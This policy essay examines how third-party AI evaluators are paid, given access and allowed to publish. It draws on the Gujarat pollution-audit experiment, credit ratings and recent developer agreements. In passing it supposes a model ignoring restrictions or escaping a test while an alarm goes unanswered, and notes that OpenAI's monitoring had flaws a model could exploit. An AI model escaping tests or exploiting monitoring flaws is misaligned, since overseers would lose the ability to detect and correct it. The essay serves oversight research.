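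A possible compromise is for government institutes to contract with outside specialists and develop tests jointly, as Thurnherr and colleagues describe. The specialists supply skills the institute lacks, while the institute controls access to classified material. Coordination makes this expensive, but it would let a group such as SecureBio contribute to a secret test of Larch without needing an invitation from Larch's developer.

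## Paying the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from Larch's developer. The developer is 90% likely to renew the contract after a mild report and 50% likely after a harsh one. The evaluator gets this year's fee either way, but a harsh report cuts its expected income from next year's contract from $900,000 to $500,000. If Larch deserves a harsh report, an honest evaluator therefore gives up $400,000 in expected income.

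These numbers are invented, but they help work out how large the penalty for a false report would have to be. Suppose someone rechecks one report in ten and catches every false one among them. An evaluator that cared only about money would write the harsh report only if the penalty for a false one was more than $4 million, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $4 million also costs $400,000 on average. Rechecking one report in five would lower the required penalty to $2 million, but if the recheckers missed half of the false reports they checked, it would go back up to $4 million.

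The problem is larger when later years' fees are counted. At these odds, an evaluator that always writes mild reports can expect ten years of fees, including this year's, or $10 million. A single harsh report cuts that to $6 million. If one report in ten is rechecked, then to outweigh that $4 million loss the penalty would have to exceed $40 million, which few evaluators could pay.

A ban might deter evaluators better than a fine. If a regulator barred an evaluator with five such contracts from all of them for a year, the evaluator would lose up to $5 million, enough to deter it in the one-year example. An evaluator with only one contract would lose $1 million at most, so a ban is weakest against evaluators that depend on a single developer.

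Most evaluators care about more than money, and if one gets a reputation for leniency, people may stop believing its reports. But a rule against fees that depend on the result, such as the one in Illinois's audit law, wouldn't remove the pressure in the example, because the fee there doesn't depend on the result and all of the pressure comes from the next contract.

AI evaluation already shows some sign of this pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and it mixes the fear of losing contracts with the fear of losing access.

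### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for about half of 473 plants.

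Under the old system, audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

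For two years, the plants in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the cost of the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

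To check auditors' honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had kept it. For fine particles in the air, these plants' auditors had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 41% of the rechecks were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

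The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors' readings for fine particles still clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants in the old system. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and a few extreme readings account for part of it. When the researchers capped those readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

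The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when the plant exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the plant was less than 50% over. More honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The results therefore don't depend on the new system attracting more honest firms. The firms apparently already knew how to audit properly and did so when they had a financial incentive.

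### Why the parts are hard to separate

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so every plant in the new system got all of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show the effect of changing only who paid.

Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling until the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, when it jumped. The bonuses may have caused the jump, but the researchers introduced them for all of these plants at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused it instead.

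Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even if a central pool paid the fees. If nobody rechecked the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and keep making up the numbers. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

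The Larch example supports the same conclusion. With random assignment and a central pool, the evaluator no longer loses $400,000 by being candid, because the developer doesn't decide who gets the next contract. Rechecks then add a penalty for lying. With no contract at stake, a modest penalty could be enough to deter it, but a developer might still offer the evaluator a bribe or other work.

| Part of the Gujarat reform | Could AI evaluation copy it? |
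|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes for standard tests, if enough evaluators qualify |
| A fixed fee from a central pool | Yes, once someone sets up a pool; the fee has to cover the real cost of the work |
| Unannounced rechecks | Yes for tests that produce scores, but much harder for judgements about overall risk |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Only where there is an agreed way to measure accuracy |

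Rechecks might be easier for AI than for factories in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. A factory's pollution varies from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings. With AI, a second evaluator could rerun one in five of the tests on the same model with the same settings. If the second evaluator designed its own tests, a higher score might only mean that it was better at drawing out the model's abilities. No quick retest could settle whether the first evaluator was right to call the risk of catastrophe "very low".

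Accuracy bonuses are riskier to copy. In Gujarat they rewarded auditors for agreeing with the rechecker, which made sense because both used the same standard methods. If an evaluator of Larch found a danger that the rechecker had missed, it would lose its bonus even though its work was better.

The fixed fee is probably the easiest part to copy, but it might do little by itself. Gujarat also had a regulator that routinely punished the worst offenders. Without such a regulator for AI, a developer might receive an honest, harsh report and release the model anyway.

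The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that recheckers might eventually collude with the auditors. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as it does with a frontier developer.

### What happened with credit ratings

Companies that sell bonds usually pay a rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the rating industry's mistakes.

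Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest how this affected the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A conflict of interest is a natural explanation for that pattern, though agencies can disagree for many other reasons.

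Griffin and Tang (2011) found a similar problem inside a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. A conflicted organisation may therefore employ people whose judgements are more accurate than the ones it issues, which is an argument for keeping evaluators separate from colleagues who sell to the same client.

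Reforms to credit rating and auditing have mostly let companies keep choosing and paying their own evaluators. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for a company to withhold a fee because of a bad rating, but it can still take its next bond to another agency. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body. It didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of such a requirement.

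In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. They also doubted that the reputations of a few large firms were enough to keep reports honest, given what had recently happened in the United States. AI evaluation has even fewer established names than accounting, so their doubt matters for anyone hoping that reputation will keep evaluators honest.

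### Who pays for AI evaluations

METR comes closest to operating without developers' money. METR says it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office.

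METR does accept a significant number of free tokens from developers, which let it use their models without paying. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement that companies had also provided computing credits. Free tokens for testing a developer's own model are hard to object to, since METR's donors would otherwise be paying the developer for the chance to check its work. But METR also uses free tokens for its wider research and engineering, and would have to pay for that use if a developer withdrew them. METR could help readers judge how much this matters by publishing how much each developer gives and what share goes to testing that developer's models.

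METR's critics are more concerned about its connections. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's ban on employees' donations addresses only part of this concern, because it doesn't mention investors. METR nevertheless published its unfavourable review of one of Anthropic's risk arguments.

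Accenture has a more obvious conflict. Anthropic is paying it directly for evaluations that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will carry out on Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. The two companies also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That figure is not Accenture's fee.

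The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025 they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps other companies adopt Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic promised to renew the evaluation contract regardless of the findings.

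The auditor Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest before the energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter about evaluators who work inside developers. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that these evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. They also opposed payments that depend on the findings and any ownership or control of evaluators by the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compares Accenture's joint business with Anthropic with the letter's standard, which the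 arrangement seems unlikely to meet.

Anthropic's test of independence is looser. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that, besides the ban on owning its shares, Anthropic requires evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it could plausibly pass this test and still have good commercial reasons to keep Anthropic happy.

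Some facts count in Accenture's favour. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, so it doesn't rely on Claude alone. The evaluation deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in others to look for what Accenture missed. Anthropic could also require Accenture to keep Faculty's evaluators apart from the staff who sell Claude, and not to tie the evaluators' pay to those sales.

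Government institutes rely on public money, so a developer can't threaten their income by taking its business elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the American and British institutes have tested the company's systems at several stages of development, but this work is voluntary. If a developer stopped cooperating, the institutes could still have funding but no systems to test. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may also be reluctant to publish a finding that would slow down its best developer.

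| Evaluator | Who pays | Main conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, with some public money | Free tokens from developers; donors' interests; ties to Anthropic's investors and staff |
| Accenture, through Faculty | Anthropic | Renewal of the contract; joint business with Anthropic |
| American and British government institutes | Taxpayers | Governments' political and economic priorities |

### A pooled fund

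A pooled fund would collect money from many sources and pay evaluators itself, as the central pool did in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about as much as large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would also choose the evaluators, and an evaluator working with a single company would have to rotate away after a set period.

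Funding evaluators through a levy on developers' capital spending could remove most of the penalty they face for being candid, and the levy would grow with the industry. But a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending of its own, so a levy on total computing spending would be harder to avoid.

Control of the fund is a more serious problem. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. But they also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Those founders could heavily influence the rules on who qualifies as an evaluator. A demanding security requirement, for example, might be reasonable and still exclude a small group that had criticised several founders.

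Voluntary contributions would also move some of the pressure from the evaluator to the fund. Suppose five developers each contribute $20 million a year, and a harsh report on Larch makes its developer ten percentage points more likely to stop contributing. The report then costs the fund $2 million a year in expected income, five times the evaluator's expected loss from candour in the first example. The fund's managers might therefore favour evaluators who cause less trouble.

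Making the contributions compulsory would largely solve this. New York already requires large developers to pay the costs of its new oversight office, though that money doesn't go to outside evaluators. If legislators won't agree to a levy, developers could commit their contributions several years in advance, with no right to withdraw them after a bad report.

Anthropic supports pooled or government funding for evaluators in principle. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026. In September the company repeated that this was the right long-term arrangement, but said it would pay Accenture directly for now because the work was urgent. Stanciuc adds that neither kind of funding exists yet.

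Anthropic can't create an industry fund alone, which is a fair reason not to wait for one. But it could give its evaluation budget to an independent trustee and let the trustee decide whether to renew Accenture's contract. No competitor would have to join, and the move would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's support than another statement. However, it would not affect Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

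Philanthropic funding has problems too. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small for the job. It also comes from relatively few donors, many of whom give to this field because they already think AI is dangerous. If a foundation were less likely to renew a grant after a reassuring report, the evaluator would face the Larch calculation in reverse, with a reason to exaggerate the danger.

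No experiment like Gujarat's has tested whether this happens. METR has published some findings that don't make AI look more powerful. One study, listed on its fundraising page, found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. But a few examples can't show what donors' preferences have kept evaluators from studying.

A pooled fund could combine philanthropic and government money with the developers' contributions, which would make it harder for any one payer to dominate. But it shouldn't become the only source of money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control AI oversight, and a single fund that chose every evaluator could lead to that. If the fund's evaluator and a separately financed one both found Larch's safeguards weak, Larch's developer would find it harder to blame the result on whoever had paid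 for it.

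## Agreeing access, scope and the right to publish

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, private evaluators in the United States generally have no legal right to see a developer's systems, so the two sides agree on access by contract. Charnock and colleagues say the contract should cover access, the handling of secret information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. They add that it may be hard to foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need.

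The public rarely sees these contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's agreements with testers, and one excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* judges evaluators' access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were undisclosed.

### Seven terms to settle

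Before assessing Larch, an evaluator would need to agree with the developer on the scope of the work, which systems and people it may see, and how long it has. They would also need to agree on who approves publication, what the developer may remove from the report, whether the evaluator may describe what is missing, and how either side can end the agreement. Bad terms on any of these points can make even an accurate report nearly useless.

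Scope determines which failures the evaluator could find. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with METR covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If a smaller run taught another model to ignore restrictions, this assessment could miss it even if METR made no mistakes.

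The terms on access to staff and information determine whether an evaluator can look for evidence or only receive it. Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI choose which employees Apollo may talk to and withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee who wants to report something embarrassing is unlikely to want the company told first. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team, so it could keep out a particular critic.

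Time matters most when the evaluator is looking for something rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of Larch's work records shows it ignoring a restriction, and the evaluator can check 1,000 randomly chosen records a day. The evaluator has an 18% chance of finding at least one example in two days, 45% in six days and 95% in 30 days. These figures assume that the developer hands over all the records. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They eventually made three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after pointing out gaps, Reuters reported.

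Developers have often kept the right to approve publication. The excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to get written approval before they publish research from their tests. One excerpt makes an exception for noncommercial research on the publicly available version of a model. Evaluators therefore had more freedom to publish results that anyone with an account could have obtained than results that depended on special access. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but METR (2026) disclosed in June that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications team as well as its lawyers. A developer with this right may never need to refuse approval, because it can delay its decision until the model is on sale, and evaluators may leave out sentences they expect it to object to.

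Even without an approval right, a contract can give the developer almost as much control over publication if the grounds for redaction are broad. One of OpenAI's 2025 excerpts defines confidential information to include anything the evaluator learns about the company's business, products or technology, along with the evaluator's own work. Suppose the evaluator finds that an alarm went off while Larch was escaping from a test and that nobody answered it for two days. OpenAI's definition would cover that finding, but a list limited to customer data, legal advice and model architecture would not. An evaluator can test any draft contract this way, using the finding that would embarrass the developer most.

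Readers also need to know when something has been left out, or they may assume the evaluators found no problems. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026, separately from the break-in inquiry. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and that the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions on their own.

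The last term to agree is how a company can withdraw. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which any company could withdraw for any reason, without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A fifth company could therefore have joined and left without being named. A company with bad results has the most reason to leave, so the companies that stay may look better than the industry as a whole. METR could have prevented secret withdrawals by announcing the participants at the start, though some might then have declined to join.

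### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard and checklist whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, describes its main requirements and how it meets them:

| AEF-1 requirement | What SecureBio does |
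|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Asks for the model as customers will get it, and for a version without safety training or filters; states publicly if its access was inadequate |
| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses any funding and other conflicts; refuses payment that depends on results |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods; controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports |
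| Transparent methods and results | Reports which tests it ran, with which settings, and how long it had the model |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property; indicates whether this materially affects its conclusions |

The standard is most useful for distinguishing the removal of confidential business information from the removal of unfavourable results, which developers' contracts tend to treat alike. SecureBio shows a developer its report before publication so that the developer can identify confidential information, but the developer has no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable.

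AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluators, but a developer that hasn't agreed to them can still offer worse terms. SecureBio itself, for example, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, and Reuters reports that evaluators in this tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under such a contract, SecureBio can keep full control over what it writes, but Anthropic can still block publication. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

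AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have also drawn criticism. The standard requires each evaluator to publish and carry out a conflict-of-interest policy. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to meet that requirement, Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore pass it while waiting to hear whether the developer will hire them. This gap matters because developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group, but a longer disclosure form could close most of it.

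Bak-Coleman's other main objection is that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluator's current report. No form could fix that, because only the developer can promise to give an evaluator access again after an unfavorable report.

### The agreements compared

Developers and evaluators have made very different agreements over the past year, sometimes with the same partner. In the table, "not stated" means that the public accounts of an agreement leave the point unclear.

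| Agreement | What the evaluator may see | Time | Control over publication | May it describe what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with their written reasoning; information on capabilities, internal use and monitoring | One month | METR, though companies could redact or anonymise their information | Yes; METR did so only for redactions it judged highly relevant |
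| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in, summer 2026 | Transcripts, in a fuller set by the last visit | Six days | OpenAI could redact non-public information | They commented on the effect of the changes |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Three weeks | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Not on their own |
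| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Evidence for a narrow review, currently one chapter of a risk report | Not stated | Anthropic must approve | Not stated |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information than in the first | Not stated | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Yes, and it may challenge them |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier), October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Not stated | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Yes, and it may challenge them |
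| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, November 2026 | Saved versions of the model, work records and monitoring records from one training run | Not stated | OpenAI may redact confidential information | Not stated |
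| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and relevant results | Six weeks | No public results on models that stay internal | Not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some lessons | Not stated |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest of these on both access and publication. Six METR employees have company laptops and office space. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, and if METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without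 revealing the text. Anthropic therefore risks public criticism if it redacts unreasonably, although readers still have to decide whom to believe.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what it can publish from interviews. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model, but no document records this. If OpenAI won't confirm it, readers might learn that the company refused to confirm a statement relevant to Apollo's second report, but not what the engineer said. Reporting the refusal is better than silence and gives OpenAI some reason to confirm harmless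 facts, but the company could still keep the most damaging ones unpublished by refusing to confirm them.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects readers' ability to assess its reasoning. Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on Apollo's reputation, so the conflicts of interest that AEF-1 is meant to control matter more as redactions increase.

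Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. The company will help OpenAI monitor training runs, debug models and improve their alignment, and its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. This work could make the models safer, and probably sooner than a public report would. But Goodfire will be helping to build part of what an independent evaluator would later judge.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four November assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Good results on all four would therefore not show whether the company is keeping to its framework. The most promising exception is a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That is close to what outsiders most need to know about a framework,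 but whether Transluce can publish it will depend on the wording of the contract.

### What the companies had promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 2026 essay that developers bring outside evaluators into their companies and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", and the company soon also endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

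In response, evaluators set out their own demands in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September about evaluators who work inside developers. The letter asks for full editorial control. It also asks each developer to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. It says evaluators should disclose their methods, the nature of their access and the broader terms of their work. Reuters reports that the letter also calls for protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

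Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits them to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could probably meet it with even the weakest agreement in the table.

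METR was more specific in its October proposal. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

While these promises were accumulating, the companies were negotiating to give evaluators narrower publishing rights. Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but it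 reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

OpenAI's answer seems inconsistent with its agreements earlier in the year. In June, METR needed approval for its whole post, and the evaluators who tested the monitoring in July and August couldn't disclose redactions on their own. OpenAI may have been describing a newer policy, since Apollo's terms do allow what it described. But the earlier agreements give evaluators reason to want any new policy in writing.

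Anthropic has largely kept Amodei's promise in the case of METR. The three forbidden categories are exceptions to full employee access, but many employees presumably can't see customer data or legal advice either. It hasn't kept the promise for evaluators in its first tier, who still need its approval to publish. Anthropic argues that a new evaluator has to learn how its models work, and a developer could reasonably want to correct a newcomer's mistakes. But a right to comment, or a reply published next to the report, would be enough for that, and a right to refuse publication goes much further.

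OpenAI's November terms fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI's announcement mentions discussions between its researchers and two of the evaluators, Apollo and Transluce, which fits her count. The company responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

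OpenAI does better on the letter's second condition. It has given access to four organisations with different specialities, and ITPro quotes it as saying that it will continue to work with several. Using several evaluators helps only if they can share findings with each other, but Reuters reported that the companies were worried about evaluators passing information to rivals.

### Three dismissals

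In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, all closely involved with the Hugging Face inquiry. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's stated reason was some form of improper information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He qualifies this with "ostensibly" and doesn't say whether he thinks the reason was justified.

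The three former employees have focused on how they think OpenAI is treating its evaluators. Korbak calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni describes watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals, after Altman had already promised far more. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate, and nobody had a good answer. All three think the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide.

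Both accounts could be accurate, because employees can share something they shouldn't have at a company that is also retreating from a promise. To judge, an outsider would need to know what information the three shared, with whom, and whether the evaluators' contract allowed it.

The dismissals affect future evaluations whichever account is right. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contact with evaluators may answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. Even when a contract grants interviews, they can produce very little if employees don't know what they are allowed to say. A written list of the subjects staff may discuss freely would help, as would a promise not to dismiss them for an honest mistake about its limits. Anthropic's encouragement to treat METR's staff like colleagues is a start, but it is weaker than protection against dismissal.

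### Depending on access

In a footnote to the report on its early-2026 pilot, METR acknowledges that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. This reliance was one reason for the silent exit. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment.

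Each of these choices is easy to defend, since careful researchers often leave out weak claims, and METR stands by its conclusions. But the pressure on METR favours the developer. If METR leaves out doubtful claims more readily when they are unflattering, its report will be slightly too kind even though every sentence in it is true. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know what METR left out. METR made a similar admission about the Hugging Face inquiry, where it and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, but also that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

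METR has no fee to lose, but it could lose the chance to do its work if developers stopped inviting it, and its staff may well care about that more than money. Donors or a pooled fund could replace a lost fee, but not access to an unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

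The evidence is mixed on how much this pressure affects METR's judgement. METR kept its access to Anthropic after unfavourably reviewing one of the company's risk arguments, and its terms have improved. It previously had to submit certain reports for approval, but none of the four companies in the pilot could block the public report, and they received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. Developers also need respected evaluators, especially after a scandal, and METR seems to have used that need as leverage.

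A contract could reduce the pressure by fixing access for several years and forbidding the developer to end it because of a finding. The developer could still hinder the evaluator by answering questions slowly, but the evaluator would have the right to say so publicly.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some things from the public and a few things from evaluators. Details of how to make a pathogen are dangerous whoever publishes them, and SecureBio withholds such details on its own initiative. A full account of the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring could have helped an attacker or a model exploit them. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

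Evaluators can also be an unintentional security risk. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Still, a small nonprofit holding secrets from several frontier developers would be an attractive target, and it can't spend as much on defence as the developers do.

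Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to manage this, such as company-owned devices, activity logs and access only to what the work requires. They also warn that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment or its credibility. An escort who prevents theft also learns which questions the evaluator is asking, and a log can show which employee's files the evaluator opened. The developer could limit this by having its security team hold the logs and not share them with the managers whose work is being assessed.

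Reuters reported that companies were also discussing whether to have employees observe embedded teams as they work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar would protect trade secrets, but it would reduce the number of evaluators available to each company in a field with few qualified people. If it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't repeat its four-company report on the same terms.

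Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the same information can be valuable to competitors and relevant to safety. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR, and a rival would benefit from knowing it. But architecture could also determine how much of a model's reasoning appears in writing, and monitors rely on that written reasoning. If a new design put less of the reasoning in writing, METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour. One solution would be to let one or two evaluators read the relevant documents on site, without taking notes, and report only whether the design affects their conclusions.

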